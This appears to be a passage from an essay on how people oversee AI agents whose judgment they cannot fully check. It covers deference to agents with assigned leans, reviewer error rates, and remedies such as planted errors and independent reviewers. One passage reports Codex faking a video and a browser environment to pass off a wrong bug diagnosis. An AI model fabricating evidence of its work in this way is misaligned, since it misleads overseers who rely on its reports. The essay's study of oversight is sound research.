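An agent's ordinary leanings can also vary with the subject. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) measured agents' beliefs about several topics, then had them analyse identical numbers under different descriptions. In all three domains tested, the agents reached a positive conclusion most often when the description fitted their earlier beliefs and least often when it went against them. Organisations rarely record an agent's beliefs alongside the decisions those beliefs affect.

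### Deference with no known cause

None of the analysts had a human adviser, so the trial shows that they deferred but not why. They may have found the agent's arguments good, or thought it more skilled than they were. Some probably wanted to save effort, since in 39% of decisions the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. KIberblick points to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer given, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. A confident colleague who spoke first and argued for only one option might have been just as influential.

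The agent's apparent objectivity may also have contributed. No participant suspected that someone had assigned the agent its positions, but the researchers did not measure how impartial it seemed. Trust in AI, research experience and education did not reliably predict who followed the agent, although a sample of 50 could easily miss a moderate effect. A trial in which a senior human analyst sent the same messages would help separate these explanations.

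The 86% figure may also be higher than it would be in ordinary work. The hidden instructions required the agent to push for an option, and the analysts, though trained in the method, were new to farming. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

### Work that people cannot fully check

The trial bears on a broader worry about AI systems that are more capable than their overseers. An overseer who cannot check such a system's outputs directly will rely on signs of reliability, such as apparent neutrality. If the system leans consistently in one direction, no single output will reveal it, and the overseer will approve the lean along with the good work.

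Some software projects already involve more than their overseers can fully understand. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code's code, and the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of it. One proposed change went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight.

Still, people can often check an agent's work. Tests can show whether code works, and people with the right knowledge can examine a system's output if they are willing to go more slowly. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals do a data-science hiring assessment with the same agent. People who left more to the agent got further through the assessment, but their solutions were more often invalid. Those with more expertise tended to split the problem up and examine the agent's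 work closely, though they finished less. Anthropic also found in Claude Code usage data that experts in the subject of a task recover more easily from errors. For now, whether people check is mostly a question of time, and an employer who bought the agent to work faster may not want to allow enough of it.

Judgment calls are harder to check than code because no test can settle them. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, which draws on interviews with 17 scientists, advises anyone who hands a data analysis to an agent to understand which methods it used and whether the results can be reproduced. The analysts in Anthropic's trial could have met both conditions and still accepted a method because a coin flip had made the agent favor it.

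### Signs of reliability

A person who doesn't redo the work has to judge it by signs such as a passing test, a clear explanation or a good record. An AI can easily produce some of these signs without doing the work. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes how Luu asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to find the change that had introduced a bug. Codex named one and supplied a video in which the feature worked before the change and failed after it. Luu found the video convincing but tried to reproduce the bug by hand, and discovered that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the failure. Luu still considered the agent a great time-saver, because the next change it named was the right one.

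People often ignore machines, as Kentucky's judges did and as doctors did when they dismissed drug alerts. This is a serious objection to the idea that overseers will trust whatever looks reliable. People ignore good advice too. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI tool outperformed two thirds of radiologists, yet giving radiologists its predictions did not improve their average performance. The radiologists didn't know when to defer to the tool and frequently overrode even its confident predictions.

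But it is easier to ignore a machine when you already have an answer. A judge can set bail without a score, and a doctor has chosen the drug before the alert appears. In Anthropic's trial, the analysts stated a preference before the agent did in only 38 of about 200 decisions. The objection therefore limits the worry to work where the overseer has no competing answer. Such work will become more common if people give AI systems tasks they could not do themselves.

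The least supported claim is that overseers rely partly on apparent neutrality when they judge an output. When experimenters described human and machine advisers as equally accurate, the machine label usually made little difference, which suggests that perceived competence matters more. But the worry doesn't depend on this claim, because any sign that is as common in leaning outputs as in balanced ones will mislead an overseer who relies on it. Fluent reasoning, clean code and a record of correct calculations can all accompany a leaning output, and an overseer can be reassured by them without believing that machines are impartial.

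### Leans that no single case reveals

A reviewer of one analysis would see that the analyst had measured yield per hectare and would have no reason to object. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, writes that an analysis can look sound while depending heavily on judgment calls that its author barely considered. KIberblick makes a related point about software, that a review that looks only for errors will not find a lean because the decision contains no error.

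A collection of analyses can show that an agent nearly always measures yield per hectare, but this consistency does not prove a bad lean, because yield per hectare may be the better measure for most cooperatives. The researchers knew their agents' preferences were arbitrary only because they had assigned them by coin flip. An organisation that finds a consistent preference still has to decide whether it agrees with it, and for that it needs someone who can argue for the alternative.

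### Deferring to a better judge

If a system is better than its overseer, deferring to it may simply be rational. For an individual decision this is often correct, even when the system leans. The earlier formula for the best weight on a machine's advice, which compares the variances of the person's and the machine's errors, needs only one more term for a known lean of size $b$:

$$w = \frac{\sigma_P^2}{\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_M^2 + b^2}$$

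Suppose an analyst's estimates typically miss by 4 points, while the machine's random errors are typically 1 point but its estimates also run 2 points too high. When averaging the two estimates, the best weight on the machine's is 16/21, or about 0.76. Giving it that weight cuts the analyst's typical error from 4 points to about 2, so refusing to defer would be a mistake.

Now suppose 100 analysts study the same question and a government averages their results. If they work alone, their errors mostly cancel out and the average typically misses by 0.4 points. If they all give the machine a weight of 0.76, they share its lean, and the average runs about 1.5 points too high. The group's average gets worse even though each analyst's own estimate improves. This assumes that the analysts have no shared bias of their own, which is generous. If they shared a 3-point bias, the machine would improve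 the group's average too.

Deferring to a better judge is rational, but it does not remove the problem, because an overseer is responsible for the whole series of decisions as well as for each one. An overseer who always follows a better system also stops making the independent estimates that could have exposed its bias.

### A good reviewer of a nearly perfect system

Intervening more often would not solve the problem. Suppose a reviewer of yes/no answers flags 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones, and reverses every answer they flag. The table shows what happens to 10,000 answers from each of two systems, one that is right 80% of the time and one that is right 99% of the time.

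| | Weak system | Strong system |
|---|---|---|
| Right before review | 8,000 | 9,900 |
| Wrong before review | 2,000 | 100 |
| Wrong answers flagged and corrected | 1,600 | 80 |
| Right answers flagged and spoiled | 400 | 495 |
| Right after review | 9,200 (92%) | 9,485 (94.85%) |

The reviewer raises the weak system's accuracy from 80% to 92% but lowers the strong system's from 99% to 94.85%. The reviewer is equally good in both cases, but the strong system gives so few wrong answers that most of the answers the reviewer flags are right. Only about 14% of its flagged answers (80 of 575) are wrong, compared with 80% for the weak system. For this reviewer, automatically reversing flagged answers stops helping once the system is right more than about 94% of the time.

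The flags are still valuable because a flagged answer from the strong system is 14 times as likely to be wrong as an average one. Investigating the 575 flagged answers would uncover 80 errors, compared with about six in 575 answers chosen at random. If the investigation always established the truth, accuracy would rise to 99.8%. To improve on leaving the answers alone, it would have to be right in more than 86% of the flagged cases (495/575). Overseers should therefore investigate flagged answers rather than simply reverse them, ideally using independent information of the kind Allegheny's call screeners had.

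This conclusion changes if accepting a wrong answer is more than about six times as bad as reversing a right one. Immediate reversal then does less harm than doing nothing, even with the strong system. For example, an overseer might block a software change that appears to introduce a security hole and investigate it afterwards.

The example also assumes an easy task for the reviewer. A more capable system's remaining errors are probably harder to spot, so the reviewer would catch fewer than 80% of them. Judgment calls like those in Anthropic's trial have no wrong answers to flag.

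### Reviewers avoid extra work

Reviewers may flag less when they have to do the resulting investigation themselves, because it takes effort. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 people in the United States, who checked an AI's suggestions for the carbon dioxide emissions shown in company reports. Each participant reviewed ten tables, all of which contained the correct figure. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to correct any suggestion they marked as wrong, and those participants were more likely to accept wrong suggestions.

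An employer who wants flags to lead to investigations should therefore have someone other than the reviewer investigate, or at least give reviewers credit for the time it takes. Paying for accuracy may not be enough, since a performance bonus had no consistent effect in the experiment.

Attitudes towards AI predicted performance better than anything else Beck and colleagues measured, including age and other demographic factors. Participants who had expressed scepticism of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate overall. The researchers could not assign these attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed in other ways, such as carefulness, and hiring reviewers for their scepticism might not improve accuracy. With a system that is almost always right, a sceptic's extra false alarms could also outweigh the extra errors caught, unless someone investigates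 each flag.

### Getting the overseer's view first

The simplest way to keep the agent's view from coming first is to have overseers write down their own before seeing it. The organisation then has a record of how often overseers change their minds, which none of the analysts' later explanations provided. A written view also gives overseers a basis for objecting to the agent's.

However, it might not make the overseer much more independent. Analysts with a stated preference still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. People can also hold on to their first answers too firmly. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses data from ten earlier datasets, in which people whose own answer conflicted with an AI's rejected wrong advice 80% of the time but adopted correct advice only 34% of the time. Analysts in the trial may have switched more often because their agent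 explained and debated the choice, which gives people more reason to switch than a bare prediction does. And someone who has worked with an agent for months may already have absorbed its lean, as participants did in Glickman and Sharot's experiments, so their first view would no longer be fully their own.

The trial's researchers also suggest that agents present the best case for each option. The agent in the trial rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently, and hearing the other case could have helped analysts see that they had a choice to make. The researchers did not test this remedy in the trial. An agent with a lean can still write a better case for the option it favours, or put that case first, so an organisation could randomise the order and have a different model write each case.

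*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to use several models. It shows that competition among AI agents with different aims can serve a user even if no agent shares the user's aims exactly, provided some weighted mixture of the agents' aims comes close to the user's. A cooperative that cares about both yield and cost could benefit from one agent that favours high yield and another that favours low cost. Two agents that both favour yield would not help, because no mixture of their aims includes cost.

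### Measuring deference and detection

An organisation can measure how much its staff defer by repeating the trial on a small scale. It would randomly assign its agent a lean on choices where either option is acceptable, then compare how often staff choose each option under each lean. With 200 such decisions and deference like the analysts', the estimate would be accurate to within about 10 percentage points. Staff should know that the organisation does this, even if they don't know when, because secretly steering employees could damage their trust.

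Randomisation can also reduce the harm from a shared lean. If a coin flip determines which option the agent recommends to each of 100 teams, the agent's influence mostly cancels out across them. Each team's result still depends partly on its coin flip, so this helps a government that combines many studies more than it helps a client who pays for one.

Planting known errors can test how well reviewers catch mistakes, but not whether they notice leans. If a manager slips 50 wrong outputs into a reviewer's queue and the reviewer flags 40, the detection rate is about 80%, give or take 11 points. Planting outputs known to be correct would measure the false-alarm rate in the same way. The manager can use both rates to decide whether a reviewer's flag justifies reversing an output or only investigating it. The planted errors have to resemble the system's real mistakes, because a reviewer who catches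 every misplaced decimal point may miss a subtle flaw in the method. The manager also has to remove the planted errors before anyone acts on them.

### Reviewers who make different mistakes

Berger and colleagues propose having the human and the AI answer separately. If their answers differ, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this procedure with more than 41,000 decisions from tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting fake videos. The procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average than giving people the AI's advice, though between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person.

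The gain came from using the AI's correct answers more often. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, tiebreakers sided with the AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who received its advice changed their minds. When the AI was wrong, tiebreakers rejected its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received its advice. People and the AI tended to make the same mistakes, so tiebreakers were often wrong on the same cases as the AI.

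This procedure would not suit a very strong AI even if the people's and the AI's errors were all independent. If two people are each right 70% of the time and the AI is right 77% of the time, the procedure is right about 81% of the time, better than any of them alone. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the procedure is right only about 91% of the time, because the two people can outvote the AI when both are wrong. With an AI that accurate, the second person should investigate the disagreement rather than just vote.

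Using another AI as the reviewer avoids the shortage of human experts, but a second copy of the same model would probably share the first one's lean. The trial's researchers warn that a shared lean could weaken the independence of AI safety reviews. A reviewing model's agreement is worth more if its developers trained it separately and it disagrees with the first model on some choices where both options are defensible.
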